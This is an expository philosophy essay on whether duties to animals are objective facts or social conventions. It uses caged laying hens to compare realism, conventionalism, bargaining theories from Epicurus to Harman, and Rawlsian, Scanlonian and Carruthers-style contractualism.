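# Are duties to animals objective facts or social conventions?

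## What would make a duty to an animal a fact rather than a convention?

Whether duties to animals are objective facts or social conventions is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. It is separate from the question of how people ought to treat animals. Suppose a farmer keeps a hen in a cage too small for it to turn round. Two people can agree that this wrongs the hen and still disagree about what makes it so. One thinks the cage would wrong the hen even if every human approved of it. The other thinks it wrongs the hen only because people accept a rule against such treatment.

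Real cages come close to the example. According to Compassion in Food Business' *The barren battery cage*, the European Union once allowed as little as 550 cm² of floor per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and now requires 750 cm² per hen in "enriched" cages. A hen needs about 1,316 cm² to turn round, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Enriched cages do not meet the welfare needs of laying hens* (2026). Both publishers campaign against cages. The comparison is also a little rough, because enriched cages hold groups and a hen can sometimes turn in space that its neighbours leave free. The measurements rest on few birds. *Space use by 4 strains of laying hens* (Riddle, Ali and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of turning that used nine hens, each alone in a small test pen.

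### Sentience, moral status and two kinds of duty

A sentient being is one that can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. *What is sentience?*, for example, applies it to any being that can feel or perceive. Philosophers also disagree about whether the capacity for good and bad feeling is what matters morally. David Chalmers argues in *Sentience and Moral Status* that a being must be conscious to matter for its own sake but need not be capable of pleasure or suffering. A hen that suffers in its cage meets all of these criteria, so we don't need to settle the dispute yet.

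A being has moral status if one can wrong it. A vandal who smashes a car wrongs its owner, not the car. *Moral status* sets two conditions: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the being, and they have those obligations for its sake. The second condition separates the hen from the car. Many philosophers add that people *owe* it to the being to treat it properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, can do without that addition. A utilitarian may condemn the cage simply because the hen's suffering counts in the total and nothing outweighs it, which is a weaker claim than saying that the farmer wrongs the hen.

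A direct duty is one people owe to the animal itself. An indirect duty concerns an animal, but people owe it to other people, or it rests on how the act affects people. For example, killing a neighbour's hen harms the neighbour, and that alone is a reason not to kill it. Immanuel Kant thought all duties concerning animals were indirect. *The Moral Status of Animals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his example of a man who shoots a dog too old to work. Kant says the man breaches no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

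We can tell which kind of duty someone believes in by asking about a case that affects no other people. If a farmer lived alone, nobody ever learned of the cage, and keeping a hen in it didn't change how he treated other people, most of the indirect reasons for giving the hen more room would disappear, but a direct duty to the hen would remain. There may be good reasons to treat a hen *as if* it had moral status, such as protecting public morals or the feelings of people who love birds, but these are not reasons to think that it has any.

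### Carbon and price

Philosophers who call a moral truth objective usually mean that it is stance-independent, or true regardless of what any person or group believes, wants or has agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the idea with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but it would be worth more if everyone came to think it was.

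A hen takes up a certain amount of space when it turns around, and no vote can change that. The legality of its cage, however, depends on what people decide. Nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages in the EU, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline. *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (Økologisk Nu, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court ruled on 25 November 2026 that the Commission must produce a new timetable. *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (FarmingUK, 2026) describes a leaked plan that would give producers a twelve-year transition. A cage might therefore be lawful in 2039 and unlawful in 2041, although the hen inside it needs the same amount of space. The dispute is over whether the wrong to the hen is independent of human decisions, like its need for space, or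 depends on them, like the law.

Believers in objective morality hold that the wrongness of an act does not depend on the minds of those who judge it. It can still depend on the mind of the animal. If caging a hen is wrong because the hen suffers, the wrongness depends on the hen's mind, and believers in objective morality can accept that. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin make the same distinction in *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?* (2019). On their definition, the standards that fix moral truth must not get their correctness from the beliefs, attitudes, agreements or conventions of "actual or hypothetical appraisers". The philosopher Gideon Rosen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism, suspected that there is no clear thesis behind talk of objectivity at all.

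Stance-independence doesn't guarantee certainty, because everyone could be wrong about a fact that doesn't depend on human opinion. It doesn't require universality either. Someone might believe that a cosmic order assigns different duties to different castes, and those duties would be objective even though they varied from group to group.

### Three questions about the hen

Arguments about keeping hens in cages often treat three separate questions as one: whether the hens suffer, whether their suffering is bad, and whether anyone owes the hens anything.

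Whether the hen suffers is an empirical question, and people on both sides of the dispute about objectivity can accept the same answer. The evidence is fairly good. *Alternatives to cages recommended to improve broiler and hen welfare* reports that scientists at the European Food Safety Authority advise against cages, and Michel (2023), in slides on the agency's work, lists restriction of movement among the welfare harms the agency considered. Riddle and colleagues are more guarded, writing that preventing hens from doing what they are strongly motivated to do "may reduce welfare", and that less is known about the effect of stopping them from flapping their wings than about dust-bathing or perching.

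A person's view about animal minds can be their only reason for denying that the farmer has wronged the hen. René Descartes thought that animals were automata with no experiences. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* points out, someone who agrees with him could also agree that if animals were conscious, people would have to take their interests into account. This person disagrees with the hen's defenders about whether hens are conscious, but may agree with them about morality.

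Evidence about hens cannot by itself settle whether how they are treated is bad. *Animal Ethics* makes this point about welfare science, where researchers studying farm housing assume that people may use animals for food so long as welfare is not poor. They also assume some view of what matters in an animal's life, whether freedom from pain, positive enjoyment or natural behaviour. The general principle, which philosophers usually trace to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is that purely descriptive premises do not logically entail a conclusion about what ought to be the case. For example, "the cage makes the hen suffer" does not entail "the farmer ought to open it" unless we add another premise, perhaps that nobody ought to make a sentient being suffer without a good enough reason.

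Conventionalists face this gap too, so the failure of facts about hens to supply the "ought" doesn't show that human beings supplied it. "This society has agreed to ban cages" also describes what is the case, and it doesn't follow that the farmer ought to comply unless one adds that people ought to keep to their society's agreements. Both arguments therefore need a moral premise, and the gap doesn't show what makes a moral premise true.

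Showing that an animal's suffering is bad doesn't establish that anyone owes the animal anything. A hen that breaks its leg in a storm suffers, and its suffering is presumably bad, but nobody has wronged it. Even when a person causes the suffering, *What is sentience?* says only that a sentient being's interests must be considered in deciding what to do. The resulting duty depends on everything else that must be considered.

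### More than two answers

A duty to an animal could be both a fact and a convention, because conventions can create facts. A diamond's price depends on convention, but it is still a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, and a jeweller can know it. Similarly, someone who thinks humans created morality can hold that caging a hen really does wrong her, and that people know this. Others deny that there are any moral facts, whether created by humans or independent of them.

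Schwenkenbecher and Rubin define moral realism as the combination of three claims: moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false; some of them are true; and their truth is stance-independent. Expressivists, on the simplest version of their view, deny that moral judgments are beliefs. Error theorists accept that they are beliefs but deny that any are true. Conventionalists, contract theorists and constructivists accept that some are true but deny that their truth is stance-independent. Realists disagree about whether moral facts fit into the world as science describes it (natural realism) or not (non-natural realism).

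| Position | What, if anything, makes it true that the cage wrongs the hen | Could everyone be mistaken about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural realism | Keeping the hen there has a natural property in which wrongness consists, such as causing more suffering than the alternatives | Yes |
| Non-natural realism | Keeping the hen there is wrong because of what the hen undergoes, and wrongness is a real property outside the scientific picture | Yes |
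| Conventionalism | The group has adopted, openly or tacitly, a rule against treating hens this way | Individuals could; the whole group could misapply its rule but not be wrong to think it in force |
| Contractarianism | Self-interested agents would agree, for mutual advantage, to a rule that protects the hen | Yes, about what such agents would agree to |
| Contractualism | Rules that people would agree to under fair conditions, or that no one could reasonably reject, forbid it | Yes, about what those rules are |
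| Constructivism | It follows from the standpoint of beings who value things | Yes, about what follows |
| Expressivism | Nothing needs to: the speaker expresses an attitude or commitment and does not describe a moral fact | A speaker may say so, and in saying so rejects everyone's attitude |
| Error theory | Nothing does: the claim tries to state an objective fact, and there are none | Everyone who believes it is mistaken |

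The table's rows can overlap. A realist can also use the contract if they take it to be a stance-independent truth that people should live by rules no one could reasonably reject. People could then use the contract to work out what is right, but it would not be what makes morality true. To avoid this confusion, Schwenkenbecher and Rubin call a theory constructivist only if it assumes no moral claims when setting up its procedure.

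Expressivism is the hardest of these views to classify. Simon Blackburn, its best-known recent defender, has tried to show that an expressivist can use all the realist's sentences, including "the cage would be wrong even if everybody approved of it." On his account, that sentence expresses an opposition to the cage that persists when the speaker imagines everyone approving of it. Saying it is therefore not enough to show that someone is a realist, and we also need to know what she thinks she is doing when she says it. Error theorists deny that the cage is wrong, but they also deny that the farmer is morally entitled to use it, because they think moral entitlements don't exist either.

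### Source and scope

All these positions are about what makes moral claims true. Which beings those claims protect is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals distinguishes beings that can recognise a moral claim from beings that others can wrong, and notes that the two groups are not the same. Nearly everyone thinks we can wrong a baby, for example, even though a baby can't recognise a moral claim.

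Where a duty comes from is a separate question from whom it covers, so the familiar pairing of objective morality with strong protection for animals, and of convention with weak protection, seems accidental. A community could adopt, for the hens' sake, a rule that farmers owe every hen room to turn round. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert grounds certain rights in joint commitments that people actually make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status notes that these rights could extend to all animals if those who receive them need not be parties to the commitment.

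Some philosophers who believed in an objective order did not think it included duties to animals. Aristotle thought that nature forms a hierarchy in which animals exist to serve human needs. Thomas Aquinas argued that beings which cannot direct their own actions are instruments for those that can, and he tied this to God as the final end of the universe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, neither regarded this arrangement as a human convention. Someone persuaded that morality is objective may therefore still conclude, as Aquinas did, that animals are instruments for human use.

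Philosophers who agree about where moral claims come from can still disagree about whether people have duties to animals. Kant and the contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard both trace moral claims to the reflective capacities of rational agents. Kant concludes that people have only indirect duties concerning animals. Korsgaard replies that much of what rational agents demand others respect, such as their wish to avoid pain, comes from their animal nature, so they must value it in other animals too.

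The scope of a duty also includes whom it binds. A being's moral status is usually understood to give a reason to every moral agent, including, in the standard example, a visiting Martian. Realists can easily accept this. But a rule that Europeans have adopted among themselves gives a reason only to Europeans, so a conventionalist must either find another reason for the Martian to spare a hen or accept that it has none.

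### Agreements made and agreements imagined

An agreement can be actual or hypothetical. Actual agreements are laws, promises and customs. They begin at particular times, they can lapse, and people who never made one are not party to it. Hypothetical agreements are ones people *would* make under conditions set by a theorist. They can't lapse, because nobody actually made them. The best-known example comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own sex, race or abilities.

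This is why the table's last column separates conventionalism from the contract theories. If wrongness depends on actual agreement, a society that has always approved of cages, and whose other rules do not condemn them, does the hen no wrong. If it depends on hypothetical agreement, that society may have been mistaken throughout its history, much as it might have been mistaken about carbon. Some philosophers count this as objectivity. Roderick Firth, who identified moral truths with the reactions an ideal observer would have, called his theory objectivist because it does not require such an observer to exist. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin instead group hypothetical appraisers with real ones. The disagreement is partly verbal, but the underlying difference matters to the hen because, of the two kinds of agreement, only the hypothetical kind could make a cage that everyone accepts wrong.

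That independence raises a difficulty about motive. The farmer may ask why the choices of imaginary people should matter to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an action may also be one that drunken Vikings would cheer or medieval samurai would find dishonourable, and nobody thinks these facts bear on what to do. Calling one set of imagined reactions "morality" does not make it matter. An actual agreement gives the farmer a plainer reason to comply, because he lives among the other parties and they can fine him or refuse his eggs. Contractarians want the same kind of reason for their hypothetical bargain, and argue that the farmer should care about its terms because keeping to them benefits him in the long run.

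## If morality is a bargain, can animals be owed anything?

If people have moral duties because everyone gains from keeping to shared terms, it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to a hen, which can't penalize a farmer or refuse to trade with him. Some of the earliest philosophers to think of morality this way concluded that nobody has such a duty. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, describes natural justice in *Principal Doctrines* as "a covenant for mutual benefit", in which people agree not to harm others so that others will not harm them. His Greek word for the covenant could also mean a treaty protecting trade between two cities.

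Epicurus adds that animals that could not make compacts "are without either justice or injustice", and so are human tribes that could not or would not make them. He refers to compacts "with one another", so he may be describing only how animals treat each other, but his followers applied the sentence to how people treat animals. In the next doctrine, he denies that justice was ever anything in itself, apart from such agreements.

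Hermarchus, who succeeded him as head of the school, used the idea to explain how law began. His book is lost, but the Platonist Porphyry set out its argument in the third century AD, in *On Abstinence from Killing Animals*. Hermarchus thought that the early lawgivers banned homicide mainly because they saw that people who lived together were safer if they did not kill each other. Those who understood this needed no other reason to comply, and the lawgivers set penalties for the rest. He allowed that people may also feel some kinship with beings like themselves. But in his view, sparing animals brought no similar benefit. Wild animals threatened the settlements, and tame ones would eat what people needed if they were allowed to breed without limit. Hermarchus added that if human beings could have made a pact with other animals not to kill each other, it would have been good to extend justice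 to them. He excluded animals because such a pact was impossible, not because of any judgment about their worth.

Porphyry rejected this conception of justice. He aimed most of his reply at the Stoics, who confined justice to rational beings, but his own definition also counts against the Epicureans. Sirkel (2021) explains in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals* that Porphyry held justice to lie in "restraint and harmlessness towards everything that does not harm". The Epicureans required a promise of restraint in return for their own, but a hen meets Porphyry's condition simply by doing no harm. He still allowed people to kill animals in self-defence. When his opponents objected that human life would be impossible without using animals, he answered that people can live well without meat, so those who kill tame animals for food do it for pleasure.

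An Epicurean could fairly ask why we should owe a hen anything just because it is harmless. Sirkel traces Porphyry's answer to his view of the good life, in which reason rules the appetites and philosophers try to resemble a god who harms nothing. Someone who doesn't share that ideal has no obvious reason to accept the definition. The definition also seems to cover plants, and Porphyry thought people should avoid harming them as far as possible, although he noted that plants can't feel the harm.

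### Gentle usage and mutual fear

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a rational species that lives among human beings but is too weak ever to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures could own nothing except what their masters chose to leave them. He adds that people are plainly in this position towards animals.

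Hume's creatures can reason, so presumably they could make and understand a promise, but they have no way to make people regret breaking one. This ground for exclusion differs from the one in Epicurus's doctrine and is harsher, because it applies to anyone who is weak enough.

Hume used "justice" narrowly, mainly for the rules of property and promising. He thought people need such rules because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. According to Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), he believed people could settle on these rules without a state to impose them. He thought the laws of humanity still limit what people may do to a hen. But the hen has no claim against its owner that it, or anyone acting for it, could press, and how well it fares depends on how humane people happen to feel.

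Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, also thought law had grown out of the power people have over each other. In a footnote published in 1789, he asked why the law had not given animals' interests as much weight as human interests, allowing for differences in their capacity to feel. He answered that existing laws "have been the work of mutual fear", and that animals had lacked the means to use fear to their advantage. He then asked why animals *ought* not to have the same consideration, and answered that "No reason can be given."

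Bentham therefore accepted the history but refused to treat it as an excuse. He compared animals with slaves, whom the law in many places still treated much as English law treated animals. He argued that a being's moral claim should depend on whether it can suffer rather than on whether it can reason, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. He had no objection to eating meat, because he thought that animals don't dread death and that slaughter is usually quicker than a natural end. But he saw no reason why people should be free to torment them.

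### Two farmers and a hen

A numerical example shows why fear and advantage protect the farmer's neighbour but not his hen. Suppose two farmers can each rob the other's barn at night. In each theft, the thief gains 2 and the victim loses 5, because the thief spoils what he can't carry. The table gives farmer A's result first and farmer B's second.

| | B keeps off | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps off** | 0, 0 | −5, +2 |
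| **A steals** | +2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by stealing. If B doesn't steal, A gains 2 instead of nothing, and if B does, A loses 3 instead of 5. B is in the same position, so without a rule they both steal and each loses 3. If neither stole, neither would lose anything. A rule against theft therefore leaves each of them 3 better off, provided that each can count on the other to keep it.

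Now suppose that A is deciding whether to buy a hen a larger cage, which would cost him 4 and spare the hen a loss of 20. The hen will do nothing extra for him if he buys it, and it can't rob his barn if he doesn't. He ends up with −4 if he buys the cage and 0 if he doesn't, so he has no reason to accept a rule that requires it. This would be true even if the hen's loss were 2,000, because the calculation includes only his own gains and losses.

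This leaves out two ways in which A can gain by treating a hen well. A starving hen stops laying, so A has a selfish reason to feed it. And B may care about hens. If B would give up 5 to get rid of the small cage, he can offer A 4.50 to replace it, and both farmers gain. But if B cared less and would give up only 3, the deal would fall through, even though the hen would still lose 20. Any duty A takes on in such a deal looks like a duty to B.

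### Mutual advantage

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most developed modern theory built on calculations like these. Gauthier argued that a rational person has good reason to become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements with people who can be expected to keep them too, because others will let only such people into profitable arrangements. In the example, two neighbouring farmers with this disposition each get 0, while two thieves each get −3. To divide the gains from cooperation, Gauthier proposed measuring each person's concession as a share of what that person could have gained, then choosing the terms that make the largest concession as small as possible. He also barred people from bargaining with what they had gained by making others worse off, so that a thief can't use stolen goods to get better terms.

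None of this helps the hen, because there is no joint gain to divide. Gauthier said that animals, along with the unborn and people born with severe disabilities, fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson reached the same conclusion about animals in *Animal Rights Revisited* (1983). He thought morality includes only those who stand to gain from accepting it and who can make and keep an agreement. Humans generally have little to gain from giving up the use of animals, and animals can't make agreements.

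Appointing a human trustee to negotiate for the hen, as courts do for children, would meet only the second of Narveson's requirements. The trustee could understand the terms and sign, but would have nothing to offer the farmer in return for the 4 he would lose. Hume's rational but helpless creatures could negotiate for themselves, but they too would have nothing to offer.

### Harman's tacit bargaining

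Gauthier and Narveson asked what rational people would agree to. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that people really do bargain over morality, mostly without noticing. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983), he argued that all of morality consists of conventions that result from "continual tacit bargaining and adjustment". He borrowed his model from Hume. Two people rowing a boat would each prefer a different speed, and they adjust to each other, without needing to discuss it, until they row at the same rate, usually somewhere between the two.

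Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, describes the agreement more exactly. Each person intends to act in certain ways on the understanding that others have similar intentions. The parties differ in power and resources, so the terms are a compromise. Since different groups reach different compromises, an act is wrong only relative to some moral framework.

Harman's best evidence that morality is a bargain was that this could explain why the duty not to harm is so much stricter than the duty to help. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, although surgeons have a duty to help their patients. Loren Lomasky's *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979) sets out Harman's explanation. Everyone, rich or poor, benefits from a strong rule against harm, so everyone can accept one. But a strong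 rule of mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and weak at the expense of the rich and strong, who would refuse it. The likely compromise is a strict duty not to harm and a weak duty to help.

*What are we arguing about?* (2005), a set of lecture slides presenting Harman's position, extends this reasoning to animals by pointing out that they aren't at the bargaining table. The rich and the poor disagree about how much the rich should give, but both can eat eggs and neither needs protection from hens. Both groups would give something up under a strict rule against harming hens, so neither has much reason to press for one.

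Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, says it is plausible that typical middle-class Americans are subject to a demand "forbidding the infliction of needless suffering on animals", though the passage does not mention bargaining. The question in the slides, why it is permissible to "cruelly abuse" animals, therefore assumes something he did not think true of his own society. The code that needs explaining gives animals some protection, though much less than it gives people. According to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of *Explaining Value*, a collection of his essays, Harman did ask why many people think it permissible to treat animals in ways they would not treat people.

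### How much does the bargain explain?

A bargaining theory has trouble explaining why people protect animals at all, though it could explain why they protect them so little, since animals take no part in the bargaining. Lomasky raised the same difficulty about charity. If the rich bargain only for their own advantage, they should reject even a weak duty to help the poor, since they would often have to give and would almost never receive. Yet most people think there is such a duty. A ban on needless cruelty to animals is even harder to explain as a bargain, because animals, unlike the poor, can't make trouble for those who reject it.

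It is also unclear whether self-interested people would all accept the strict rule against harm. Lomasky credits Christopher New with the example of a strong but poor man whose neighbour is weak but rich. The rich man would gladly agree that neither should harm the other. The strong man has little to fear and much he could take, so he would give something up by agreeing and get nothing in return, as the farmer would in an agreement with the hen.

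A second paper, *Relativism and Rights* (Lomasky, 1980), argues that Harman said too little about his bargainers for anyone to work out what they would agree to. Harman linked strength with wealth because the rich can afford armies, but the poor usually outnumber the rich, and numbers are a kind of strength too. Rich and poor people are about equally likely to need a new organ, so one might expect them to agree more readily on sharing organs than on sharing income. Infants have very little bargaining power, yet people count killing them as a serious harm.

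A defender of the bargaining theory could reply that real people care about more than their own safety and wealth. Parents care about infants, and plenty of people care about animals. If they bargain with these concerns in mind, they will press for rules that protect infants and animals, and others will give way to some extent in return for something else. This seems right as a description of politics, and it fits the European campaign against cages, where the people who signed the petition had some leverage on behalf of hens that had none. It may also help explain why, as Bentham noticed, Hindu and Muslim societies had paid some attention to the interests of animals. Mutual fear can't explain the difference, since animals were no more able to frighten people in India than in England.

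But the reply limits what the bargain can explain. Lomasky points out that actual people come to the bargain with moral convictions and try to write them into the agreement. If some of them already think that cruelty to hens is wrong, the bargain may explain how much protection hens end up with, but not where the conviction came from. Harman could say that it came from earlier rounds of bargaining, but that raises the same question about those rounds. Lomasky suspected that nobody could tell a credible story in which beings with no moral beliefs come together and agree on a moral code, though he admitted that he could not turn the suspicion into an argument. Another problem is that a theorist who may add whatever concerns are needed to get the right result can fit almost any code, including one that protects hens better than people.

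### Weak humans

If people owe nothing to those who have nothing to offer, then they owe nothing to hens, but also nothing to an abandoned infant or a severely disabled adult with no family, who can't reward the farmer for his restraint or punish him for the lack of it. The objection also covers people who can reason, since Hume's creatures could. Hume remarked that Europeans' superiority over the "Indians" had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice towards them. He also wrote that women in many countries lived in near-slavery, but he thought they usually won a share in the rights of society through their charm and address, so on this account even women's rights seem to depend on bargaining power.

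Tom Regan, the American philosopher best known for defending animal rights, made the objection in an essay reprinted in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*. He argued that on the crude version of contractarianism, victims' suffering doesn't matter if "no contractor, or too few of them" cares about it. By that reasoning, apartheid would have been acceptable if few white South Africans had been upset by it.

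Gauthier has a partial answer to the apartheid case. Black South Africans could make agreements, had much to offer and could resist, so rational people bargaining without advantages gained through past coercion would not have accepted apartheid. Narveson has an answer for infants and disabled people. Children grow up to be parties to the agreement, their parents care about them, and an accident might one day disable anyone, so people have reasons of their own to protect those who can't bargain.

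These answers cover most human beings, but they give an odd account of why it is wrong to hurt an infant. If the infant has no parents and will die before growing up, most of the reasons no longer apply, yet few people would conclude that cruelty to it is less wrong. Pets raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a dog whose owner loves it gets protection that a stray does not, though both feel pain. Gauthier largely accepted this result. Contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon instead change the conditions of the agreement so that power no longer determines its terms.

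### From explaining a code to justifying it

Even if the bargaining theory explains why people tolerate small cages, it doesn't follow that they are right to. Lomasky argues that a convention can explain why people hold a moral belief without justifying it, and that finding out about the convention is more likely to weaken the belief. Someone who learns that the duty to help is weak only because the rich refused to accept a stronger one has less reason to think that helping really matters less than not harming. Bentham reasoned about animals in the same way, and once he had traced their legal position to mutual fear, he saw no remaining justification for it.

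Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false. If morality is just what people have settled on, learning how they settled on it can't show that they got it wrong. Lomasky agreed that a committed relativist would be unmoved, but he thought the reply was circular. Harman had defended relativism as the best explanation of people's moral intuitions, and one of those intuitions is that a grossly unequal bargain does not settle what anyone owes, so he couldn't dismiss that intuition for conflicting with relativism. The charge has some force, though a theory can be the best explanation of most of our beliefs and still require us to give up a few. In a note to his 1994 article "Explaining Value", Harman acknowledged that some explanations of why people value things may undermine the conviction that those things have value.

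The slides *What are we arguing about?* offer the conventionalist two further replies. One is that an unequal deal is still fair if both sides agree to it, as when a bank sets the finance charges and the customer signs. The other is that an unfair deal is still a deal, and the weaker party has to make the best one available. These replies may work between rich and poor, but they don't help a farmer justify caging a hen, because the hen didn't agree to anything. The farmer can still say that no agreement forbids the cage.

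The disagreement extends to rights. Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, argues that relativism is the only plausible foundation for natural rights, the rights people have simply because they are people. Lomasky replies that if rights arise from an agreement, people have them because of the agreement, not simply because they are people. For the same reason, a hen cannot have a right simply because it can suffer if the bargaining theory is true.

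However, conventionalists don't have to approve of whatever their society does. Harman denied that arrangements are just whenever they fit a society's accepted principles of justice. People can judge another society by their own principles, and they can use some of the principles they accept to criticise other principles. An American who accepts that needless suffering is wrong can ask whether anyone needs slightly cheaper eggs. If not, the principle counts against keeping hens in cages, even if nearly everyone has always bought the eggs. Many successful moral arguments have this form, and they don't need to appeal to stance-independent facts.

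This kind of criticism works only on people who accept a suitable principle, or would if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Harman held that moral demands apply only to such people. His example was cruelty to animals. Relying on the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of Hopi morality, he suggested that a typical Hopi did not accept as strong a demand against making animals suffer as an American did, and that this was not due to ignorance or irrationality. If so, the stronger demand applied to the American but not to the Hopi, although an animal could suffer equally at the hands of either.

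The same would be true of a farmer next door who knew exactly what the cage did to the hen and was unmoved without being irrational. His neighbours could outlaw the cage and fine him for using it. But Harman thought it a misuse of language to say that such a person *ought* not to act as he does, and gave the example of a contented hitman whom no moral consideration could move. Lomasky answers that telling the hitman so is pointless but not meaningless, because it makes sense to say it *about* him to somebody else. Neighbours can likewise tell each other that the farmer ought to get rid of the cage, even if telling him would be pointless.

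## Would a fair agreement protect animals?

Bargainers who know their own strength have no reason to offer terms to a hen, or to a person who can neither help nor hurt them. John Rawls thought terms reached this way were unjust. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked instead what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know the general facts of psychology and economics, but not their own class, intelligence, sex, strength or values. Each wants to do as well as possible once the veil lifts, so they look for things that are useful whatever a person's plans, such as wealth, power and self-respect. Rowlands (2009), in *Animal Rights*, compares this to having someone cut a pizza without knowing which slice he will get, which gives him a selfish reason to cut it evenly.

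Rawls concluded that these people would choose equal basic liberties and fair access to good positions, and would allow inequalities of wealth only where the poorest also gain from them. The veil gives the strong man who saw no point in a rule against harm a reason to want one, because behind it he doesn't know whether he will turn out to be weak.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), lets people keep their knowledge but gives them a different aim. Each wants, above all, to find rules that everyone else with the same aim could accept, and an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any rules that allowed it. The advocacy group Animal Ethics explains that a person may reject a principle that burdens him unless every alternative would burden someone else more. Suppose a farmer wants to drain waste into a stream that his neighbour drinks from. He would have to buy a tank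 if dumping were banned, but she would lose her water without a ban. She can therefore reject a rule that allows the dumping, but he can't reject the ban, whichever of them is stronger.

Rawls was cautious about whether the contract covers animals. He held that people owe equal justice to "moral persons", meaning beings with a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. But he said only that being a moral person was sufficient for equal justice, and left open whether it was necessary. Rowlands points out that Rawls heavily qualified his remarks excluding animals, with phrases such as "presumably" and "or so it is generally believed". Rawls did not claim that the contract could settle how people should treat animals, though he thought the question "of the first importance".

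### Humans in, animals out

In *The Animals Issue*, an essay that shares its title with his 1992 book, Peter Carruthers sums up his conclusion as "Humans in, animals out." He accepts that most animals feel pain and fear, and assumes for the sake of argument that their experiences are conscious. But he thinks they lack rational agency in a demanding sense, which requires the ability to govern one's behaviour by general rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and to consider what would happen if most of a community adopted a given rule. In his view, any being with this ability has full moral status, including a rational Martian, or a chimpanzee if chimpanzees turned out to have it.

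Carruthers wants the contract to explain where moral truths come from without positing anything that science could not accept. The contractors therefore may not appeal to moral beliefs, because their agreement produces moral truth. They will still protect all rational agents. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, nobody knows which rational agent she will be, and under Scanlon's test, rational agents would veto any rule that left them out.

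Carruthers faces an objection similar to the one Gauthier faced about weak humans. Infants and people with advanced dementia are not rational agents, so if a lack of rational agency deprives animals of moral status, it should deprive these humans of it too. Carruthers attributes a version of this challenge to Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian philosopher, and responds by giving non-rational humans moral status for a different reason.

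The contractors want rules that will keep the peace, so they need rules that people can bring themselves to obey. People care about their children and ageing parents as deeply as they care about anything. If the rules protected infants and people with dementia only as property, the state could use infants in painful experiments or kill people with dementia for their organs, provided it compensated the relatives. The contractors foresee that families would resist with violence, so they give moral status to every human being.

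*Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Carruthers's 1992 book, illustrates why protecting children as property would not be enough. If your parked Mercedes traps a man in a mine shaft and he would otherwise have to wait five days to get out, he may destroy the car, however much you love it. No parent could accept the destruction of a child on those terms. Carruthers also argues that because no sharp line separates adults of low intelligence from severely disabled ones, a rule that excluded some humans would invite unscrupulous people to exclude more. He sees no such danger in excluding animals, because the line between them and humans is sharp.

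Some stable societies have allowed infanticide or left old people to die. Carruthers replies that traditional beliefs, often religious ones, sustained those practices, and that modern societies can't rely on beliefs that nobody may question. He adds that many of these communities were close to starvation and withdrew help rather than killing. His reply may be right, but it makes an infant's moral status depend on what people in modern conditions would tolerate.

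Carruthers says the same argument would not protect animals. Some activists have used violence on animals' behalf, but they act on moral beliefs, which the contractors must set aside. Attachment to pets doesn't depend on a moral belief, but he doubts that it is universal and thinks it is rarely as deep as attachment to relatives. If the state orders the killing of a dangerous dog, it would be unreasonable for the owner to take up arms, just as it would be unreasonable to kill to save a condemned house. In any case, an argument from pets would protect only the kinds of animal that people commonly keep as pets.

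It isn't clear that the contractors may ignore the activists. They are allowed to know the facts of human psychology, including the fact that some people will fight for animals, and they can take account of this without sharing the activists' beliefs. Carruthers could answer that any group of fanatics could then make its creed part of morality by threatening violence. That is a good reason to ignore threats, but contractors who ignore them are no longer choosing rules simply to keep the peace.

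### Cruelty as a fault of character

Most people think that it is wrong to torture a cat, and that the reason has something to do with the cat. Carruthers admits that a theory has a serious problem if it can't account for this. He imagines Astrid, a woman who leaves the solar system forever in a private rocket with no radio. Out of boredom, she uses her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, so she doesn't upset any animal lovers, but he agrees that what she does is very wrong.

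He argues that the act is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, and that people judge other harmless acts in the same way. Suppose a man collapses in a hotel bar, and a doctor in front of him keeps sipping her martini because she knows that dozens of other doctors have seen him fall. The man gets help just as quickly as if she had stepped in, but her inaction shows that she is callous.

The contractors would want people to develop dispositions such as kindness, as well as agreeing on rules, because people often have to act quickly and without much thought. Kindness is a virtue, and the contractors would require it, because it benefits other people. A kind person will still help a suffering animal for the animal's own sake.
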